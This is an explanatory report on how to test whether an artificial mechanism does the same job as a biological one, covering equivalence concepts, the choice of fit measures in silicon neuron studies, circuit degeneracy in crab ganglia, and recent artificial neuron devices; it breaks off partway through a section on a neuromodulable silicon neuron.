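# Testing whether an artificial mechanism does the same job as a biological one

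## What it means for two mechanisms to do the same job

Neuroscientists and engineers often claim that an artificial device or program does the same job as part of a nervous system. They have claimed this about chips that respond to light somewhat as a retina does, and about trained networks that sort pictures somewhat as the visual cortex does. In each claim, the *target* is the biological part or process, and the *candidate* is the artificial circuit, algorithm or network meant to do the same job. Whether the claim is true can affect, for instance, whether researchers can learn about the brain from experiments on the candidate, or whether a device could one day replace damaged tissue.

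"The same job" is ambiguous. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both add, but that doesn't mean they add in the same way. Before testing whether two mechanisms do the same job, researchers have to specify what is supposed to be the same.

### Behaviour, function and mechanism

The history of colour vision illustrates the difference between behaviour, function and anatomy, which are easy to confuse. In 1856 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed that three primary colours are enough to account for every colour people perceive. This is a fact about behaviour, which is what an outside observer can record. The physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz explained it by proposing three kinds of nerve fibre, each sensitive to a different but overlapping part of the spectrum, whose combined activity determines the colour a person sees. His explanation was a claim about function because it described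 what certain parts contribute without describing the parts themselves. Helmholtz admitted in 1868 that anatomy gave it no support.

Finding the mechanism took another century. According to *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, researchers found three kinds of cone cell in the retina, each with a different pigment. When a pigment molecule absorbs light, it changes shape, which sets off the cell's electrical response.

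A *mechanism* consists of parts and activities whose organisation produces an effect. The *operative function* of a part is what it contributes to the work of the larger system, as opposed to its side effects. Helmholtz got the function right without knowing the mechanism, so evidence for a function can be good even when the mechanism is unknown.

### Marr's levels

The vision scientist David Marr gave the best-known scheme for sorting such descriptions. In *Representing Visual Information*, he began with two levels: what a system computes and why, and how it carries out the computation. His example was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. The mathematics of the transform belongs to the first level. The second level covers the ways to compute it, such as the fast Fourier transform, which is a quick digital procedure, or an arrangement of coherent light.

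In his 1982 book *Vision* Marr worked with three levels, and the course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* lay them out with his example of a cash register:

- The computational level is the theory of addition: adding zero changes nothing, and the order of the numbers makes no difference. (The "why" is that these rules suit shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the bill should not depend on which item reaches the till first.)
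- The algorithmic level is the procedure: add the rightmost digits first and carry if the sum exceeds 9.
- The implementation level is wires and transistors.

### Two adding machines

Suppose two sealed machines each accept a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 and print the sum.

The carrying machine adds the way a child does on paper. It stores the 100 sums of two single digits. For 347 + 585, it looks up 7 + 5, gets 12, writes 2 and carries 1. It then looks up 4 + 8, gets 12, adds the carried 1 to make 13, writes 3 and carries 1. Finally, it looks up 3 + 5, gets 8, adds the carried 1 and writes 9, which makes 932. The table machine instead stores all 1,000,000 answers and prints the entry at row 347, column 585.

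The machines give the same answer for all one million pairs in the range, so we cannot distinguish them by their answers within it.

Timing will. Say the carrying machine spends one tick of its clock on each column and one more on each carry. It then needs two ticks for 12 + 13, five for 347 + 585 and six for 999 + 999. The table machine needs the same time for all three. Overall speed is no guide, because either machine could have a faster clock; the evidence lies in how the time changes from problem to problem. (Not every table gives a flat line, either. If the machine had to read its table from the start of a long tape, the time would depend on where the entry sat, and 900 + 1 would take longer than 347 + 585.)

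The two machines differ even more when damaged. If one entry in the carrying machine's small table is corrupted so that 7 + 5 comes out as 11, every problem with a 7 above a 5 in any column goes wrong. That is 29,701 of the million problems. Each answer is too small by 1, 10 or 100, or by a sum of these, so 777 + 555 comes out as 1,221 instead of 1,332. If one entry in the table machine is corrupted, exactly one problem goes wrong, perhaps by a large amount. If that problem is 347 + 585, the machine still gets 585 + 347 right.

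If we instead break the part that carries, the machine fails on the 833,625 problems that need carrying but still solves the other 166,375. To produce the same pattern in the table machine, someone would have to corrupt each of those 833,625 entries separately, and no others.

### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn supplied the usual names for what the two machines share and what they don't. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, even if their internal steps differ. They are *strongly equivalent* when they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) equates weak equivalence with agreement at Marr's computational level and strong equivalence with agreement at his algorithmic level. That is roughly right, although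 Marr's computational level also covers why a system computes what it does, which matching outputs don't show.

A third machine could follow the carrying machine's procedure in outline and print the same answers, yet fail the condition about basic operations. Suppose it carries column by column but stores no digit sums, so it finds 7 + 5 by counting up five from 7. It would take longer on 1 + 8 than on 1 + 1, though neither sum involves a carry. Pylyshyn (1984), in the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*, proposed the criterion that an operation is not basic if the effort it takes varies with the input. A loop that runs more times for larger numbers must therefore consist of smaller steps. He called two programs "complexity equivalent" when their effort varies with the input in the same way, and considered this necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

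Psychologists use the same reasoning on people. Saul Sternberg asked participants to hold a short list in memory and say whether a test item was on it. If people check the list item by item and stop at a match, they should search about half the list on average before a "yes" and all of it before a "no", so each extra item should slow "yes" answers half as much as "no" answers. Sternberg found that extra items slowed both answers equally, and concluded that people always search the whole list. Errors can also show which procedure someone is using. A child who takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column will answer 26 to 52 − 38, and will keep making that kind of mistake. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton used such errors in children's arithmetic, without timing data, to work out detailed rules behind what had looked like random slips.

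The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone can never decide between models that predict the same behaviour. Pylyshyn replied that not all behaviour is evidence of the same kind. A model should produce the answer itself, while the response time is evidence of how the system produced that answer. A model that printed a time beside each answer would not explain how the system works, however well the times fitted.

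The adding machines suggest that each of them was partly right. Timing does distinguish the machines as described. But an engineer could add a delay circuit to the table machine so that its timing matched the carrying machine's. Timing would then wrongly suggest that both machines worked the same way, and only looking inside would reveal the difference. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* concludes that psychology must combine research on the procedures people use with research on the brain processes that realise them.

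The difficulty has an exact form. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, treat a system as a set of states with a rule $\delta$ for moving between them and a rule $o$ for producing outputs. Starting from state $x$, the response to a sequence of inputs $w$ is

$$b_x(w) = o(\delta^*(x, w)),$$

where $\delta^*(x, w)$ is the state that the system reaches after the whole sequence. Two states count as the same if $b$ agrees for every possible $w$. On that definition a big enough lookup table is equivalent to any system whose responses it stores. Kanai and Ma, whose interest is in whether a simulated brain could be conscious, think this too permissive. Their remedy is to compare what happens inside as well: how each *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part made to see what follows, alters each internal quantity that an observer could read.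 Corrupting 7 + 5 was an intervention of this sort.

This report uses "strong equivalence" in Pylyshyn's sense because his terms are the established ones. Richardson and colleagues use it for a match on seven features of how a solver works, such as repeated trial and revision, and call Pylyshyn's stricter notion "hard equivalence". They consider his standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers, and they may well be right.

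### Which effects count as the function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Most people would call pumping its function and the noise a by-product, and philosophers have two main accounts of why.

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its causal role, meaning what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. The investigator picks the capacity, breaks it down into simpler capacities, and continues until physical laws explain each of the simplest ones. A part's function therefore depends on which capacity the investigator picks. The heart's function in circulation is to pump, but the noise it makes also has a function in a doctor's diagnosis with a stethoscope. Critics object that this account counts too many effects as functions.

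On the selected-effect account, a part's function depends on its history. Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the function of a thing is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea in terms of natural selection. On their view, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that caused them to persist and spread. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function and the noise they make is a side effect. The account also handles malfunction well, since a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping and is failing at it. This is harder to say on Cummins's account, because that heart now contributes nothing to circulation.

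How function is defined affects what a candidate has to reproduce. Some modern heart pumps push blood in a steady stream, and a patient who depends on one may have no pulse that a nurse can feel. Such a pump can qualify if the function is to move blood, but not if the capacity under study includes diagnosis by listening to the heart. On a strict selected-effect view, a chip may reproduce the effect for which evolution selected the target without having that function in the way the target has it, because the chip has no ancestors. If the target tissue is diseased, copying what it now contributes would require a different device from doing what healthy tissue evolved to do.

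Laboratory tests mostly fit the causal-role account, because an experimenter can measure what a part contributes now but can rarely measure what selection favoured in its ancestors. But the experimenter must name the capacity beforehand. Otherwise, any effect the candidate happens to share with the target can be called a function after the results are in.

### One function in different materials

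All of this presumes that something other than living tissue could do a nervous system's work. The usual support is multiple realizability, the thesis that physically different systems can have the same mental state. Hilary Putnam put it into the philosophy of mind in the 1960s. His argument of 1967, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts, started from the great variety of animals that seem capable of pain. If creatures with very different brains can all be in pain, then pain cannot be identical with one kind of brain state. (Living circuits seem to offer a small-scale version called degeneracy, in which structurally different mechanisms produce the same output.)

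Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, think the multiple realizability thesis owes much of its appeal to its defenders describing mental states coarsely and brain states finely. They call a human and an octopus both "hungry", but describe the two brains in such detail that they have nothing in common. The argument weakens when the same level of detail is used for both, because the brains have similarities at a coarse level and the hungers differ at a fine one, in what food each animal seeks and how. Bechtel and Mundale add that neuroscientists already work across species. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the cortex in the early twentieth century, drew on 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded.

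This doesn't show that multiple realization never happens, but it is a useful check on claims about machines. Someone who reports that a network "sees as people do" despite being "built quite differently" may have described how it sees in less detail than how it is built.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a function limits what can perform it. In brains, signalling is closely tied to metabolism. Neurons respond to diffusing chemicals such as nitric oxide as well as to electrical pulses, which complicates the familiar thought experiments in which chips replace neurons one at a time. Cao therefore thinks a whole brain's functions are much less likely to be realizable in another material than Putnam supposed. But Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter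 there.

### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if there is a plausible mapping between elements of the model and elements of the target mechanism. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, activities, properties or organisational features, and the dependencies among those variables must correspond to causal relations among the components.

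It is less clear how much has to correspond. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, points out that Kaplan, writing separately, required only that at least one variable and one dependency have a counterpart. By this very lenient standard, each of the two adding machines would nearly qualify as a model of the other, since both have a place that holds the first number and an answer that depends on it.

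Ross's main complaint is that the requirement excludes good explanations. In 1948 Alan Hodgkin found that some crab neurons, now called class I, begin firing at a very low rate and speed up smoothly as the input current rises. Researchers have since found the same behaviour in rat hippocampus, in crustacean motor neurons and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly in their ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. There are over 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels alone. Why do such different cells behave alike? Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved in 1986 that a whole family of models, all of which go from rest to firing through the same kind of mathematical transition, reduces to one equation:

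$$\theta' = (1 - \cos\theta) + (1 + \cos\theta)\,r$$

Here $r$ is the input and $\theta$ is a position on a circle, where one full turn is one firing of the cell. When $r$ is negative, $\theta$ settles at a resting point. When $r$ is positive, $\theta$ circles repeatedly at a frequency proportional to $\sqrt{r}$, so the firing rate rises smoothly from zero, as Hodgkin observed.

The variable $\theta$ describes the state of the whole cell and corresponds to no ion channel, and $r$ comes from outside the cell, so the equation fails the mapping requirement. Ross argues that the equation and the proof together still explain why so many different neurons share a behaviour, and that adding channel detail would spoil the explanation because the detail differs from cell to cell. Kaplan and Craver had already called such shared patterns "merely suggestive" and held that each neuron's firing still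 needs its own explanation. Defenders of mechanistic explanation have also answered a related argument about standard operations that different circuits perform across brain areas. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* maintains that such cases do not call for a separate, non-mechanistic kind of explanation.

Ross seems right about the class I neurons, but the point only partly helps someone defending an artificial candidate. They can say that a circuit belongs to the same class as the target and shares that class's behaviour. To say that the circuit produces the behaviour in the same way as a particular target, they still need a mapping with more than one entry.

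Researchers also have to specify the mapping between the two mechanisms before they see the results. An observer with enough freedom to relabel a system's states can match almost any system to almost any computation in a single recorded run. Kanai and Ma therefore require the correspondence to hold across a range of inputs and perturbations.

### What a testable claim has to state

*Functional equivalence* is the claim that candidate and target make the same contribution over a stated range of conditions and within a stated tolerance. Take the loose remark that a camera chip with red, green and blue filters does what the cones of the eye do. To become testable it needs seven items:

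1. **Target.** The three types of cone in a human retina with normal colour vision.
2. **Candidate.** The three sets of filtered pixels on the chip.
3. **Function.** Turning the spectrum of a light into three signals that settle which lights look alike.
4. **Mapping.** A rule that gives each cone type's signal from the pixel signals. If light of spectrum $L(\lambda)$ falls on a cone type with sensitivity $S_i(\lambda)$, the signal is $\int L(\lambda)\,S_i(\lambda)\,d\lambda$, and the pixels follow the same formula with their own sensitivity curves. An exact match for all lights is possible only if each cone curve is a fixed weighted sum of the three pixel curves. Ordinary cameras only approximate this.
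5. **Range of conditions.** Steady light at daylight levels, say. In starlight the cones hardly respond.
6. **Tolerance.** How far the predicted cone signals may stray from the measured ones, perhaps 2 per cent.
7. **Interventions.** Which changes to the parts should have matching effects. With the green-filtered pixels switched off, for example, the chip should confuse the same lights as a person who lacks the corresponding cones.

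The last item can change the conclusion that the others support. If each pixel curve is a blend of all three cone curves, in proportions that the mapping can undo, the chip will pass every colour-matching test exactly. But with one set of pixels switched off, it will generally confuse different lights from the ones a colour-blind person confuses, because each set combines the sensitivities of all three cone types.

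## Matching inputs and outputs, and what a match leaves open

The most direct way to test a candidate is to give it the inputs the target receives and compare the outputs. Single nerve cells suit this test because an experimenter can pass current into a cell through a fine glass pipette and record the voltage across its membrane. The voltage drifts up and down and occasionally jumps in a *spike*, the pulse of about a millisecond that neurons use to signal to one another. A circuit that turned the same currents into the same voltages would be weakly equivalent to the cell over the currents tested.

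Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, set out to build such circuits for two kinds of rat neuron. One came from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and the other from the part of the brain stem that controls breathing. They hoped such implants could eventually take over from diseased neurons.

### From a living cell to the settings of a circuit

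The candidate is an analogue circuit, in which voltages vary continuously as they do in a cell. It consists of artificial ion channels, and its equations resemble those that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the nerve impulse. A sodium channel, for instance, has an activation gate, which opens quickly as the voltage rises, and an inactivation gate, which shuts the channel a little later. In the circuit each gate produces a current, and the channel passes the difference between them. The simplest version has sodium, potassium and leak channels. Apart from a tiny stray current, its voltage $V$ obeys

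$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = (I_m - I_h) - I_n + I_{\text{leak}} + \alpha I_{\text{inj}}.$$

$C$ is the capacitance, $I_m$ and $I_h$ are the sodium activation and inactivation currents (their difference counts only when it is positive), $I_n$ is the potassium current, and $\alpha$ scales the injected current $I_{\text{inj}}$ to suit the circuit. Even this version has 22 adjustable settings, such as the voltage at which each gate opens and how fast it opens. The hippocampal version has six kinds of channel and more settings.

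To find the settings for a particular cell, Abu-Hassan and colleagues used drugs to isolate it from its neighbours in a slice of rat brain. They then injected it with 60 current waveforms, each ten seconds long. The waveforms combined sudden steps, which draw responses from both slow and fast channels, with chaotic fluctuations, which make the cell's state depend less on what happened much earlier.

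They then took a short stretch of the recording, 940 milliseconds for the hippocampal cell, and had a computer search for the settings that minimised the squared difference between the recorded and modelled voltages. During the search, a temporary correction pulled the model towards the recording. In a successful fit, this correction shrinks to almost nothing.

Finally, they fixed the settings and ran the equations forward with the injected current as the only input, first for the next 1,960 milliseconds and then for other waveforms. This was a *held-out test*, which uses data that played no part in the fitting. It is much harder to do well on than the fit itself, because a model with dozens of settings can match one second of voltage for many reasons.

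Abu-Hassan and colleagues solved the circuit's equations on a computer and compared the resulting voltages with those of the living cells. The claim about silicon therefore also depends on a chip behaving as its equations predict.

### The twin experiment

They tested that link on a real three-channel chip. With the same settings and input, the chip and the equations gave closely matching voltages. In a *twin experiment*, they then treated the chip as an unknown cell, fitted the equations to 600 milliseconds of its voltage and checked whether the fit returned the settings they had chosen. No one can run this check on a living cell, because its true settings are unknown.

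The fit recovered some settings almost exactly. The setting for the speed of sodium activation was 100 both on the chip and in the fit, and the leak channel's resting voltage was 0.70 volts on the chip and 0.695 in the fit. Other estimates were far off. The maximum activation and inactivation currents of the sodium channel were both 5 on the chip, but the fit gave 9.7 and 8.9. It also gave 1.1 instead of 0.33 for the speed of inactivation. Abu-Hassan and colleagues attribute the less accurate estimates to measurement error and regard the overall agreement as good.

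The fitted equations still predicted the chip's voltage under new currents very well, including the shape of single spikes. This is possible because the channel passes the difference between the two gate currents, so nearly doubling both changes the result far less than doubling one would. Accurate voltage predictions are therefore weak evidence about these particular settings, even on a chip whose equations are known.

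Net currents are probably on firmer ground. In the fit to the hippocampal cell, the sodium current peaked at 6.2 times the potassium current, and an earlier model of such cells had used a ratio of 5.8. (That was a ratio of conductances, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.)

### How the measure decides the verdict

Abu-Hassan and colleagues report that their models agreed with the living cells to between 94 and 97 per cent over the 60 current protocols. The measure behind these percentages is

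$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{A}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(V_i - \hat V_i\right)^2},$$

where $V_i$ is the recorded voltage at moment $i$, $\hat V_i$ is the prediction, and $A$ is 1.8 volts, the full voltage range of the circuit. That range corresponds to 145 millivolts in the cell. Despite the symbol, this isn't the $R^2$ of statistics textbooks, which compares the errors with how much the data vary. A flat line at the average voltage would score zero on the textbook measure. It can score above 90 per cent on this one.

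They also report a *spike coincidence factor*, which ignores the voltage between spikes and asks whether the spikes fall at the right times. The main text doesn't print a formula. The usual one is

$$\Gamma = \frac{N_{\text{coinc}} - 2f\Delta N_{\text{cell}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(N_{\text{cell}} + N_{\text{model}}\right)} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - 2f\Delta}.$$

$N_{\text{cell}}$ and $N_{\text{model}}$ are the numbers of spikes in the two records, and $N_{\text{coinc}}$ is the number of spikes that match to within $\pm\Delta$. If the model fired at random at its average rate $f$, about $2f\Delta N_{\text{cell}}$ spikes would match by chance. The formula subtracts this number, so a chance-level match scores 0, and the last factor scales a perfect match to 1.

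The two measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a cell fires 10 spikes in 2 seconds, each simplified to a block 1 millisecond wide and 100 millivolts high, with a constant voltage between spikes. A model matches the constant voltage exactly and also fires 10 spikes, but only 3 are on time and the other 7 are 8 milliseconds late.

Each late spike causes 2 milliseconds of error: one where the cell fires and the model doesn't, and one where the model fires and the cell doesn't. In total the prediction is wrong by 100 millivolts for 14 of the 2,000 milliseconds. The root mean square error is $100\sqrt{14/2000} \approx 8.4$ millivolts, which is 5.8 per cent of 145, so the voltage agreement is 94.2 per cent. For the spikes, take a window of 2 milliseconds. The firing rate is 5 per second, so chance accounts for $2 \times 5 \times 0.002 \times 10 = 0.2$ matches, and

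$$\Gamma = \frac{3 - 0.2}{10} \cdot \frac{1}{0.98} \approx 0.29.$$

A model that never fires would have a better voltage agreement, 95.1 per cent, even though its coincidence factor is zero. It would be wrong for only 10 milliseconds, because it would miss the cell's spikes but add none at the wrong times.

The choice of window matters just as much. With a window of 10 milliseconds instead of 2, all ten spikes of the original model count as matches and $\Gamma$ rises from 29 to 100 per cent. Abu-Hassan and colleagues don't give their window in the main text, which makes their coincidence factors hard to compare with anyone else's. Comparing them with one another is more informative. Before turning to living cells, they had fitted the three-channel equations to a neuron simulated with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and they scored that test in the same way:

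| Target | Test | Spike coincidence | Voltage agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated neuron | Two tests | 97% and 91% | 96.4% |
| Hippocampal cell | Rest of the fitted recording | 29% | 94% |
| Hippocampal cell | Another current | 43% | 95.5% |
| Respiratory cell | Rest of the fitted recording | 71% | 95% |
| Respiratory cell | Another current | 56% | 94% |

Spike coincidence is more than 60 percentage points lower in the worst hippocampal test than in the simulated neuron, while voltage agreement is only about 2 points lower. Voltage agreement can't support a claim about spike timing, because it is almost the same whether the timing is nearly perfect or poor. The introduction to *Optimal solid state neurons* describes the 96.4 per cent figure as the accuracy of predicted spike times, although the results section derives it from the voltage.

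A good model could still score low, because living cells don't repeat themselves exactly. Abu-Hassan and colleagues point out that random fluctuations shift a cell's spikes even under a constant current. If a hippocampal cell's own spikes coincided only 35 per cent of the time from one run to the next, a model's score of 29 per cent would be excellent. That score should be compared with how often the cell's spikes coincide across repeated runs of the same waveform, but the main text doesn't give that figure.

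It also depends on what the cell is for. The respiratory neurons help couple the heartbeat to breathing, and for an implant with that purpose, producing bursts in the right part of each breath may matter more than placing every spike within 2 milliseconds. The respiratory model might do well by that standard, but someone has to state the standard and score the bursts before claiming that the circuit does the cell's job. The University of Bristol's *World first as artificial neurons developed to cure chronic diseases* described chips "that behave just like the real thing", which claims far more than the scores support.

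The range of conditions was narrow as well. All the current entered at the cell body, whereas in a living brain most signals arrive on the dendrites, the branches that extend from the cell body. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, and Abu-Hassan and colleagues say that a model of a cell working in its natural setting would need a second compartment for the dendrites. The respiratory model made its largest errors when the injected current drove the voltage lower than it had gone during the fit.

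### Many circuits with one rhythm

A candidate that matched its target on every measure could still work differently inside, as the two adding machines did. How much can the inner workings of nervous systems differ while still producing the same outputs from the same inputs?

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder gave the best-known answer in 2004, in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*. They studied the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In one of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with a different combination of cell properties and synapse strengths, and looked for those whose rhythm resembled the living circuit's. They found many, and some with almost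 indistinguishable rhythms had very different cell properties and synapse strengths.

This is degeneracy, and Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, give it an exact form. Write $\theta$ for the settings of a neuron and $x(\cdot\,;\theta)$ for the activity that results. The neuron is degenerate if there are two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$, far apart, for which

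$$x(\cdot\,;\theta) \sim x(\cdot\,;\theta').$$

The sign $\sim$ means "counts as the same output", and the investigator has to choose whether that requires, for example, the same frequency or the same firing pattern. A coarser criterion lets more mechanisms pass, so a claim that a candidate reproduces a rhythm "to within 10 per cent in frequency" leaves far more possibilities open than a claim that it reproduces every spike.

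Circuits that produce the same rhythm when left alone can react very differently to the same disturbance. If conditions stay the same, their internal differences don't matter, and an engineer can build whichever circuit is cheapest. Fyon and colleagues encountered the problem when they tried to switch a simulated four-legged walker from gallop to trot by changing its neurons' properties. Fixed changes are unreliable when the neurons differ internally, so they used a controller that monitors each neuron's state and adjusts its channels until the neuron reaches the required mode. The controller worked in 200 networks whose channel conductances varied up to fivefold.

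### Escape and release

Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022), in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, showed the same thing with living neurons. They took pairs of cells from the stomatogastric ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis* and isolated them with drugs, which left the cells silent. Then they joined each pair with a *dynamic clamp*. In this technique a computer reads each cell's voltage, calculates the current that an imaginary synapse or channel would pass at that voltage, and injects it. (Wiring a whole electronic neuron into a living circuit, which a later section covers, extends the idea.)

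The artificial synapses made each cell inhibit the other. Morozova and colleagues also gave each cell an artificial H current, an inward current that builds up while a cell is inhibited and pushes it back towards firing. The pair then fired in alternating bursts, and it could do so in two ways:

- In *release*, the active cell tires. Its voltage falls below the threshold at which it inhibits its partner, and the partner is free to fire.
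- In *escape*, the inhibited cell recovers while the other is still active. Its voltage climbs above the threshold, and it shuts the other cell off.

The position of the threshold decides which of these happens. To place a circuit on a scale between them, Morozova and colleagues compared the threshold $V_{th}$ with the cells' average voltage $\bar V$:

$$\text{ERQ} = \frac{\bar V - V_{th}}{\bar V}.$$

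ERQ values below about −0.04 indicate escape, values above about 0.1 indicate release, and values in between indicate a mix of the two. A circuit that averages −50 millivolts with a threshold of −54 has an ERQ of −0.08, so it works by escape. One that averages −42 with a threshold of −36 has an ERQ of 0.14, so it works by release.

Across a range of synapse and H current strengths, the escape and release circuits did not differ significantly in burst frequency, the size of the voltage swings, spikes per burst or spike rate within a burst. Morozova and colleagues conclude that it is "practically impossible" to identify the mechanism from spikes recorded in an undisturbed circuit. That seems too strong for these circuits. The duty cycle, the fraction of each cycle that a cell spends firing, averaged 19.5 per cent in escape and 42.4 per cent in release, with little spread in either group. Someone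 who knew both figures could have made a good guess at the mechanism, but no such figures would exist for a circuit whose cells no one has characterised.

Heat revealed a much larger difference between the circuits. When the experimenters warmed them from 10 to 20 °C, a range these crabs experience in the wild, 9 of the 15 release circuits stopped oscillating. Escape circuits kept oscillating at a steady frequency, as long as the two cells were reasonably similar. Warming lowered the cells' resting voltage from −59 to −64 millivolts on average and shrank their spikes by about a third. A release circuit relies on spikes to deliver its inhibition, so smaller spikes left it with too little inhibition to keep the cells alternating.

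In those experiments the artificial currents, unlike real ones, stayed the same at every temperature. When Morozova and colleagues made the strength and speed of the artificial currents double over the same 10 degrees, both kinds of circuit kept oscillating, but the escape circuits sped up while the release circuits held roughly the same frequency. Predicting the effect of heat therefore requires knowing both the mechanism and how its parts respond to temperature.

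The two kinds of circuit also differed under *neuromodulation*, the process by which chemicals such as dopamine or serotonin change how neurons respond without rewiring them. Several of the crab's modulators act through the same inward current, so the experimenters injected an artificial version. It slowed the release circuits from 0.29 to 0.22 cycles per second and left the escape circuits at 0.24. It also restarted all four of the heat-stopped release circuits they tested. Strengthening the H current sped up escape circuits and slowed release circuits. This would probably be the most useful of these interventions for telling the two kinds apart, since the direction of the change is enough.

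Something similar may happen in intact crabs. The gastric mill rhythm, which drives the crab's chewing, has versions that look alike but depend on different input neurons. Warming by 3 °C abolishes one version, while another persists from 7 to 25 °C. Morozova and colleagues suggest that the temperature-sensitive version works by release and the other by escape, though no one had yet shown this.

An engineer copying one of these crab circuits could have matched its burst frequency, spike rate and spike count with the wrong mechanism, and would have discovered the error when the temperature rose. The artificial circuit must therefore match the living one under disturbance as well as at rest. Changing the temperature or one current is a mild way to tell mechanisms apart, and ablation, which removes a part altogether, is a harsher one.

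### Artificial neurons of 2025 and 2026

Engineers have since announced several devices that they compare with biological neurons, and the word "match" covers quite different achievements in each case.

*Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values* (2025), by Shuai Fu and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, addresses a problem with earlier artificial neurons, which typically used signals about ten times too large, and too much energy, to work at the scale of living cells. The new device contains a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The team built it with protein nanowires from bacteria that, according to UMass Amherst, generate electricity. It works at about 60 millivolts and 1.7 nanoamperes, according to the technology site Refractor.

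Fu and colleagues report matching the signal's amplitude, the energy and timing features of a spike, the response to different frequencies, and how the firing can be tuned. With chemical sensors attached, the device also changes its firing in response to ions and neurotransmitters. They also connected it to living heart cells, rather than neurons, and used it to interpret the cells' state in real time.

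For a device that has to exchange signals with tissue, amplitude may be the most important item on that list. Frequency is easier to match because neurons' firing rates vary so much. *An ion-electronic hybrid artificial neuron with a widely tunable frequency*, on another 2025 device, cites rates from 0.2 spikes per second in some respiratory neurons to several hundred in auditory ones. Almost any spiking circuit could match some biological neuron on frequency. The list omits the kind of test that Abu-Hassan and colleagues ran, in which a model has to predict when one particular neuron will fire under a new input.

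In *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex*, Midya, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared their device with recordings from three areas of the monkey cortex, one visual and two involved in planning and preparing movement. The device is a diffusive memristor, in which silver atoms drift between two electrodes and form conducting threads that keep breaking. The drifting is partly random, so the device's firing is too, as it is in the cortex.

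They compared irregularity. If $\Delta t_n$ is the interval between one spike and the next, the two measures are

$$CV_1 = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta t_n}{\text{mean of } \Delta t_n}, \qquad CV_2 = \text{mean of } \frac{2\,|\Delta t_{n+1} - \Delta t_n|}{\Delta t_{n+1} + \Delta t_n}.$$

$CV_1$ measures how irregular the whole record is, and $CV_2$ measures how much neighbouring intervals differ. Plotting one against the other gives a point for each neuron. Midya and colleagues plotted the device at many voltages, resistances and capacitances and drew the tightest convex outline around its points. The outline contained all the neurons from the visual area and one movement area, and about 70 per cent of those from the second movement area. A small change in voltage could move a single device between the two movement areas' regions of the graph.

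Neither number changes if every interval becomes ten times longer, even though the neuron then fires ten times more slowly. Reversing the record also leaves both unchanged. The convex outline, meanwhile, includes areas with no device points. Midya and colleagues describe the cloud of points as shaped like a hammer, and a convex outline around a hammer encloses empty space beside the handle. The comparison shows that one device can be tuned to many degrees of irregularity, which is useful for building hardware that has to behave randomly in a controlled way. It doesn't test whether the device would respond to a given input as any of those neurons did.

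Midya and colleagues also gave the device a rhythmic voltage and found that it fired most at a preferred frequency, as neurons in the visual area do when an animal watches a moving pattern. In simulations, the device's preferred frequency rose as the input grew stronger, just as the visual neurons' preferred frequency rose with the pattern's contrast. But the device responds best when the input matches its own natural firing rate, about 140 spikes per second. Midya and colleagues acknowledge that the visual neurons fire much faster than the pattern alternates, and receive the signal only after several earlier stages of processing. The similar frequency preferences may well have different causes.

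The silicon neuron that made the news in November 2026 has a stronger claim to resemble its target inside. Mendolia, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems*, wanted a circuit that switches between single spikes and bursts, as relay neurons in the thalamus do under neuromodulation. In a relay neuron, single spikes report how strong an input is, while a burst acts as a "wake-up call" that something has changed. The circuit represents the neuron's state with three currents, which change at fast, slow and very slow speeds:

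$$\begin{aligned}
\tau_f \dot I_f &= -I_f + G_f\left(S_f(I_f) + S_s(I_s) - I_s - I_u + I_{\text{app}}\right)\\
\tau_s \dot I_s &= -I_s + G_s I_f\\
\tau_u \dot I_u &= -I_u + G_u I_f
\end{aligned}$$

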